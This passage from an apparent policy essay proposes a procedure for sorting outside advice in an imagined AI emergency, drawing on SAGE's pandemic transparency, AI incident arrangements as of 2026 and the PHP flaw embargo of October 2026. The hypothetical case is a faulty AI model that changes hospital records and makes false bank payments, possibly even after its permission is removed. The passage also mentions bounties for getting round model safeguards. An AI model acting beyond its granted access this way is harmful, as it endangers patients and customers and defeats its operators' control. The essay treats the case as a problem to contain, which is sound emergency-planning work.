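At first SAGE's advice was secret, because by custom the government did not release minutes until an emergency was over, and because ministers wanted to consider options in private. Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of 30 press conferences in March and April 2020, but outsiders could not check which science they meant. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, responded by setting up Independent SAGE, a group that debated the evidence and published its own advice.

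The government released some SAGE papers on 20 March and the minutes of all the meetings so far on 29 May. Hallett reports that later minutes normally appeared within two weeks unless ministers were still considering the policy. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found that the government had not always met even its own target of publishing within a month. SAGE discussed outdoor spread on 18 June, five days before ministers relaxed the two-metre rule, but the *SAGE 42 minutes* (2020) appeared on 14 August, eight weeks after the meeting.

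Early publication lets outsiders find errors while there is still time to correct them, and makes it harder for ministers to blame scientists for political choices. According to the Inquiry's evidence, most SAGE participants would have welcomed early publication. However, publishing only the scientific advice gave a false picture, because ministers also heard economic advice that outsiders could not read. There was no economic equivalent of SAGE, and the Treasury thought it impossible to model the overall cost of a lockdown meaningfully.

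The two main arguments for withholding information are candour and security. An expert may be less willing to voice a doubt that could appear in a newspaper the next day, so SAGE's minutes did not attribute comments to individuals. Personal safety is a related worry. In a press survey of advisers in late 2021, three quarters reported significant abuse, and SAGE let a small number of participants keep their names private. The security argument is that publishing the trigger for the model's fault would help attackers.

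Hallett's fourth recommendation is that governments publish scientific, economic and social advice, along with the minutes of expert groups, as early as possible. She allows exceptions for reasons such as national security, personal safety and commercial confidentiality. In its reply of March 2026, the UK Government agreed that transparency is important but promised less. Under 2024 guidance, SAGE's papers and minutes will appear "as and when appropriate", and the Government Office for Science will try to publish them as soon as it can. For other technical advice, the government promised only to keep its guidance under review. The government of the day would weigh the risks, including that publishing advice about a novel emergency could cause harm.

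That risk is real in an AI emergency, but it applies to only part of the advice. A ministry could publish how confident its experts are, what options they considered and whether any disagreed, while withholding the condition that triggers the fault. Commercial confidentiality is a weaker reason for secrecy, because a developer could use it to hide evidence that its training caused the harm. The government's reply also leaves the decision about what to withhold to ministers whom the advice might embarrass. Ministers could immediately show the full record to a few security-cleared people who have no part in the response, such as members of a parliamentary committee, and let them challenge anything withheld without a good reason.

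## A sorting procedure for an AI emergency

By late 2026 governments and AI companies had several arrangements that would help in an AI emergency. Most were meant to find flaws, test models or report incidents, and hardly any would give the hospital engineer somewhere to send a proposed fix.

### What exists in late 2026

| Arrangement | What it provides | Route for outside proposals |
|---|---|---|
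| Company rewards for flaws | Payment for security flaws or ways round a model's safeguards | Only for the kinds of flaw each scheme covers |
| US voluntary framework | Government access to leading models before release | None found |
| US cyber incident plan | Severity levels and a group to coordinate agencies | None found |
| British crisis structures | A lead ministry, COBR and SAGE | By invitation |
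| China's emergency guidelines for generative AI | Severity levels and steps for each phase of a response | None found |

Governments may have private routes that they have not published.

OpenAI has paid outsiders for reporting security flaws since 2023, and Anthropic also pays researchers who find ways around its models' safeguards. Someone who can make the faulty model delete records on demand might qualify for one of these schemes, but the hospital engineer, who knows how to protect the ward but has found no flaw, probably would not.

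In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. It is unclear what technical advice the department took before the withdrawal, or from whom. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government spent those nineteen days checking a real danger or correcting a mistake.

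The American plan for cyberattacks is more detailed. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, describes a December 2024 draft update with six levels of severity, from white to black. In a major incident, the FBI would investigate and counter the threat, while the cybersecurity agency CISA would give technical help to the organisations affected. A model that does harm without an attacker might not count as a cyber incident.

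In Britain, scientists attend SAGE by invitation, so an engineer with a good idea would need to know somebody who was going.

China has written the most specific instructions for companies. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They recommend that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and assess their own response after an incident. Zhang and colleagues still consider China's mechanisms for preparing for AI emergencies underdeveloped.

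Other countries mostly have less. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Legal deadlines would be too slow to fill the gap. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and in the imagined case all 5,000 proposals would have arrived by then.

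### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026 experts had to prepare a fix for two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, while keeping the details secret. The flaws could let an attacker take over a server.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that one of PHP's own developers noticed the problem behind one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody found a way to exploit it. The security team worked out several possible fixes, each with a drawback, such as breaking older software. Because the team decided by consensus, it could not settle on one, and work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server. The fix then became the top priority and was ready about ten weeks later.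 The team has since begun to let a majority decide.

*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) cites a Foundation board member who said that nearly 100 software and web hosting suppliers received the details in confidence so that they could prepare fixed versions. The details stayed secret until two days before the planned release on 22 October.

It then broke in three ways. On 20 October a forum user posted the flaws' reference numbers, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. The user had not known about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it. The Foundation believes this helped others write attack code faster, according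 to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Then Chainguard, one of the suppliers, deliberately published fixed software at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, about six hours before everyone else. Attackers could study that software to find the flaws it fixed.

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, defended the decision. After one of the original researchers hinted that something was coming, Chainguard found the same problem in one night with an AI model and a basic prompt. Lorenc also cited reports from other suppliers that attacks had begun. Nils Adermann, the Foundation's board member, answered that people had only been probing. Amazon later reported an attempted attack on 17 October, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The PHP team had reserved the right to release early on "evidence of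 active exploitation", but the two sides evidently disagreed about whether failed attempts counted.

The official fix came less than 23 hours after the leak. By 13:44 UTC on 21 October, WordPress' *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026) was urging site owners to install it at once. Krazit (2026) reported in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* that many owners had already taken their sites offline as a precaution. The EU's computer emergency team had suggested disconnecting applications from the internet if owners could not install a fix immediately. According to InfoQ, other owners spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to check that it had worked.

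Many servers could not use the fix. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Fixes also reach servers more slowly than browser updates reach users. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the Foundation, discussed this problem with Barnes in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (2026).

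*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers tried to exploit the flaws on a large scale soon after the release. The mass break-ins that many people feared did not follow. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) credits the secrecy and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

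In an AI emergency, secrecy will probably also last days at best. If each of 100 organisations has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaks is 63%. With twelve organisations, it is 11%. But telling fewer organisations leaves more hospitals and banks unprepared when the details come out. The team should therefore tell only a few people the cause of the fault, and tell many more how to protect themselves.

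### The procedure in outline

This proposed procedure draws on evidence from the pandemic, the oil spill and software security. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the time limits are mostly guesses that an exercise could improve. Each limit is the latest acceptable time, so a fix that takes five minutes to try and five to undo should not wait until day three.

| When | Step | Who | Time limit | Likely failure | Fallback |
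|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–6 | Name one owner | Developer's chief executive | 1 hour | The obvious person has to look for the fault | A deputy chosen in advance takes over |
| Hours 0–6 | Publish questions and a form | Owner and one engineer | By hour 6 | Lawyers or managers delay them | Publish a standard form that asks only what people saw |
| Hours 6–48 | Group duplicates and screen | Clerks and readers | 12 hours from a proposal's arrival | Proposals come in faster than people can read | Read one from each group, in an order that AI suggests |
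| Hours 6–48 | Move dangerous details to a closed channel | Security officer | 1 hour from discovery | The details leak | Issue a warning and protective steps written in advance |
| Days 2–4 | Review and test | Specialists and a test lead | 3 hours a review, 1 day a test | Nobody can reproduce the harm | Try the most reversible measure at one hospital |
| End of day 4 | Give full advice | Owner and science adviser | One page, updated daily | Experts disagree | Report both views and the quickest test between them |
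| From the first fix | Monitor | Hospital and bank staff, with the developer | Daily, for at least a month | Harm is too rare to show whether the fix worked | Extend the fix to more sites and keep checking by hand |

### Hours 0 to 6

Suppose hospitals report the faulty model at 9 a.m. on a Monday. By ten, the developer's chief executive names an owner, who decides which proposals are reviewed or tested. The owner should know the product well but not be one of the few engineers who could find the fault. Others can advise, but the owner does not need their agreement. PHP's security team shows what can happen when everybody has to agree on a fix and every fix has a drawback. The lead ministry names one official to deal with the owner, so requests don't arrive from six departments.

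The owner's first orders do not depend on outside advice. Engineers stop all updates to the model, keep every log and save a copy of the current version, because staff can destroy evidence while trying to help. According to Matthews, CISA warned in 2022 that organisations might lose forensic evidence in the first two days after a cyberattack. The owner also asks hospitals to keep an extra copy of their records.

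By three in the afternoon the owner publishes a few precise questions, such as:

- What did the model do, at what time, and which tools could it use?
- Has the model changed a record anywhere after staff removed its permission to do so?
- How can a bank let the model read payment instructions but not alter them?

People can answer these without knowing what the engineers suspect. The notice should also list what the team has ruled out. It should not name a suspected trigger, because Chainguard needed little more than a hint to find the PHP flaw.

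A one-page form goes up with the questions. The hospital engineer might fill it in like this:

| Field | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | I don't know the cause. The model can't alter records if it has no permission to. |
| Evidence | It changed 14 records on two wards last night, all through its own account. |
| Test | Remove the permission in a test system, then ask the model to correct a record. |
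| Time needed | Ten minutes to change the setting and an hour to test it. |
| Harm if wrong | Nurses enter changes by hand, and some drug orders will be late. |
| Reversibility | We can restore the permission in minutes. |

People can answer "I don't know the cause" on the form. Requiring a diagnosis would exclude those who can offer only a protective measure, and such people supplied most of the useful ideas during the oil spill.

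Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the fastest reports to handle include the exact software version and a small program that triggers the problem. Reporters most often give too little detail about what an attacker could achieve, which determines how serious the flaw is. The equivalent in an AI emergency is the "harm if wrong" field. People who like their own fix have little reason to think about that harm, so a reader may have to call and ask.

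Some people with something to contribute will not have time to fill in even a one-page form. A nurse, for example, should be able to phone and have a clerk fill it in during the call.

### Hours 6 to 48

At a steady rate, about 420 proposals will have arrived by hour 6 and 3,300 by hour 48. If they contain up to 1,000 different ideas, grouping them by idea and spending ten minutes reading one proposal from each group takes about 220 hours. Twelve people can do this in two ten-hour days. The readers might come from customer support, a reserve of volunteers or another company, and they should not include anyone looking for the fault.

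PHP's team uses a similar procedure. It uses an OpenAI model to help find reports with the same cause and suggest which to read first, but a person decides on every report. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 flaws and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, did not reproduce or were not security flaws. It still had a backlog, even with far fewer reports than an AI developer would face. Reports of ordinary bugs go to a public list instead, and an AI developer could likewise send billing complaints and general ideas on AI safety elsewhere.

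A reader marks each idea for one of four actions: test it now, send it for a full review, ask the sender one question, or hold it. Holding an idea is better than rejecting it because one that looks useless now may fit evidence found two days later. When engineers learn something important, such as that the harm occurs only at night, a clerk can search the held ideas for anything related.

Readers should also separate what a sender saw from what they suggest. A bank clerk may suggest a hopeless plan but also mention that the first false payment came two minutes after a software update. That observation should go to the engineers straight away, even if the readers reject the suggestion.

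Every sender gets a reference number and can look up the result on a website. This is polite, and it also protects secrecy. Daubois asks people waiting for an answer not to raise the flaw in public as a reminder, because that tells everyone about it before there is a fix.

### Dangerous information

Some proposals will contain information that could make the emergency worse. The clearest example is the condition that triggers the harm. Others include a working method of attack, a list of hospitals that are still unprotected, and patients' records attached as evidence. A fix can also be dangerous if it reveals the flaw it repairs.

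The form should therefore be private from the start, with a box to tick if the answer could help somebody do harm. Readers will find other proposals whose senders did not realise they were dangerous. In either case, the security officer moves the details to a closed channel within an hour and leaves a neutral line in the main queue, such as "claims to know the trigger; test under way". Other readers can then see that someone is dealing with the idea without learning the trigger.

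About a dozen people should have access to the closed channel: the owner, a few engineers, the security officer, someone from the AI institute and one technical person from each affected sector. The institute's representative should see everything in it. A developer might otherwise mark a proposal as dangerous because it blames the company's own training methods.

The group should agree on the first day what would end the secrecy and who decides. In the PHP case, Chainguard considered failed attacks enough to end the secrecy, but the Foundation did not. A clearer rule might require the owner to publish protective steps within two hours if the trigger appears on a public website or if two organisations independently see somebody use it. Members should also know that they may protect their own systems at any time but may not publish the fix without the owner.

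Secrecy should cover as little as possible. A hospital can remove the model's permission to change records without knowing the trigger, so the developer can give every customer that advice on Monday. This makes a leak on Wednesday less serious.

### Days 2 to 4

On the earlier assumptions, about 54 ideas go on to a three-hour review each, which takes eight specialists two days in total. Reviews should start as soon as the first ideas pass the screen, because otherwise the specialists would be idle until Wednesday morning and then have too much to do.

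Two reviewers work separately, one on the argument and one on the logs. The test lead then tries the most promising fixes in a copy of the hospital's system, starting with those that have the highest chance of success per hour. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told Matthews that companies sometimes test hurried updates less well, and blamed such updates for recent outages. If a minister asks on day three why the team is still testing, the team should explain that risk.

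The only specialist in hospital permissions will probably become the bottleneck. That person should review only the proposals nobody else can judge, and a second specialist from an expert register should be on call by Tuesday.

The tests may also fail to reproduce the harm, especially if it depends on something found only in real hospitals. The team then has to learn from the hospitals. It can ask one to try the most reversible measure, choosing a hospital where staff are already checking every record and keeping the developer's engineers on the phone.

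### Advice and the first step

The company and the ministry can't wait until Friday to hear anything. The owner sends them half a page at hours 6, 24 and 48 with the best current explanation and the steps already under way. The full advice follows at the end of day four. It might read:

> Removing the model's permission to change records will probably stop most of the harm in hospitals (about 80% confident). It will not protect the banks. One of our six engineers expects the model to reach the records through a scheduling tool, and a two-hour test would show whether it can. Hospital staff can enter changes by hand for about a week.

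The minister can act on this without understanding the model, and can see that the hospitals will need something better within a week.

The hospital engineer's proposal would have moved much faster because it needs no diagnosis, takes an hour to test and is easy to undo. If a reader saw it at 8 p.m. on Monday, engineers could test it that night, and one hospital could adopt it on Tuesday morning.

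It takes longer to know whether such a step has worked. Suppose 40 hospitals use the model and each has averaged one wrongly changed record every five days. If the first hospital removes the permission and sees no wrong changes for a day, that is weak evidence, because it had an 82% chance of a day without one anyway. It would have to go 15 days without a wrong change before the chance of that happening by luck fell to about 5%. If ten hospitals remove the permission together, the same test takes a day and a half, and with all 40 it takes about nine hours.

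A trial at one hospital can therefore show within hours whether a measure disrupts the wards, but not whether it stops the harm. Once the first hospital has coped for a few hours, the owner should quickly extend the measure to the others. Every hospital should know in advance what would make it reverse the measure, such as a drug order arriving more than an hour late.

If an attacker may be involved, a fix aimed at the trigger itself should reach everyone at once, because the first copy released could reveal the trigger. The developer can do this by changing the model on its own servers. If customers have to install the fix themselves, they should all receive it at the same time, after the permission change has protected them.

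Monitoring has to continue after the harm stops. It took four weeks to discover that PHP's fix was incomplete. The developer should also ask which customers cannot use the fix, such as a bank running an old, unsupported version. They may have to disconnect the model.

### If the emergency lasts six hours or six months

An emergency that will be over in six hours leaves no time for a public call for proposals. About 420 would arrive, and reading them would take twelve people nearly all six hours, leaving no time for testing. The owner should call perhaps ten people from an expert register, choose a reversible step within the first hour, and reconsider it every hour. One clerk can search the incoming messages for new reports of harm and ignore everything else. The proposals may still help afterwards, when engineers look for the underlying cause.

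If the emergency lasts six months, the opposite mistakes become more likely. A team may keep working in two-day bursts until its members are exhausted, as British advisers were in the pandemic. From about the third week, it should review proposals once a week, replace the owner and the readers regularly, and pay outside experts. It also has time for methods that are too slow at first, such as offering a prize for solving one precisely described problem, collecting structured estimates from experts, and publishing the failed fixes.

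Temporary measures also become expensive. If entering records by hand costs the hospitals £20,000 a day, a week costs £140,000, but six months cost about £3.6 million. Tired clerks will also make mistakes of their own. The owner should give every temporary measure an end date, when somebody has to decide whether to renew it.

### If the company and the government disagree

A ministry might want the model switched off while the developer wants to restrict one tool. They should find out what they disagree about before they argue over who is in charge. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether the restriction stops the harm, the AI institute can run a test that both sides have accepted beforehand, lasting at most perhaps twelve hours. If they agree about the facts but weigh lost revenue, delayed operations and deleted records differently, a test will not help, and the person with legal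 authority has to decide. That person should record both positions and the reason for the decision.

Until then, each side can take the steps it controls. The ministry can ask public hospitals to remove the model's permission, and the developer can disable a tool. Where two measures conflict, it usually makes sense to start with the one that is quicker to undo. The measure that sounds more cautious is not always quicker to undo, because a hospital may need days to recover from a sudden shutdown.

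If the government forces a withdrawal, it should publish the question it asked its experts, how confident they were in their answer, and what evidence would allow the model's return. It can do this without revealing dangerous details, and outsiders could then at least judge whether a nineteen-day withdrawal was reasonable.

### If the company withholds data

A developer may hold back logs for good reasons, such as patients' privacy, or because the logs are embarrassing. Advisers often can't tell which, so they should ask for something specific, such as a random sample of 300 sessions from Sunday night, with names removed, within six hours. Refusing that request is much harder to explain than refusing to hand over everything. If the sample can't leave the building, evaluators already working inside the company could check it there.

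If the data still do not come, the team should turn to customers such as hospitals and banks, which have their own records of what the model did in their systems. If thirty hospitals each sent twenty sessions, the team would have 600 sessions that the developer did not choose. These can show whether the harm depends on a customer's settings, but not what happened inside the model.

Employees of AI companies are another source. Wasil and colleagues imagined an emergency in which worried staff at an AI company did not know whom to contact, and recommended that the US government set up a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies. The hotline would be useful if callers had legal protection and somebody checked their claims like any others.

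The advice to ministers should state which of the company's claims nobody has been able to check. Missing data don't prove a claim is false. But if the developer blames customers' settings and won't share the logs, the ministry should prefer measures that work whichever side is at fault.

### Whether to ignore outsiders in the first days

Many engineers would leave all outside proposals unread until about day three. By then they would know more about the fault and could ask better questions, and they would not have spent the most important hours sorting proposals. Insiders have the logs, most outside ideas are useless, and an attacker can send a harmful fix as easily as anyone else. Most of those who repaired PHP were insiders or specialists they already trusted, and nobody asked the public for ideas.

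But PHP's developers also knew about part of the problem in 2024 and did not see how dangerous it was until outsiders showed them. These outsiders were professionals, and Calif was working under an official audit programme, so the case supports inviting capable people early more than issuing an open call. The researcher who stopped WannaCry was uninvited and did so on the first day, so waiting until day three would have been too late for someone like that.

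Engineers lose almost no time to outside advice if twelve people who could not have helped find the fault read it first. These readers pass on only new observations of harm, fixes that take minutes to test, and claims to have found the trigger. A small developer may have nobody to spare for this. If so, it should take reports of harm from its customers, phone a few experts it trusts, and save everything else until somebody is free to sort it.
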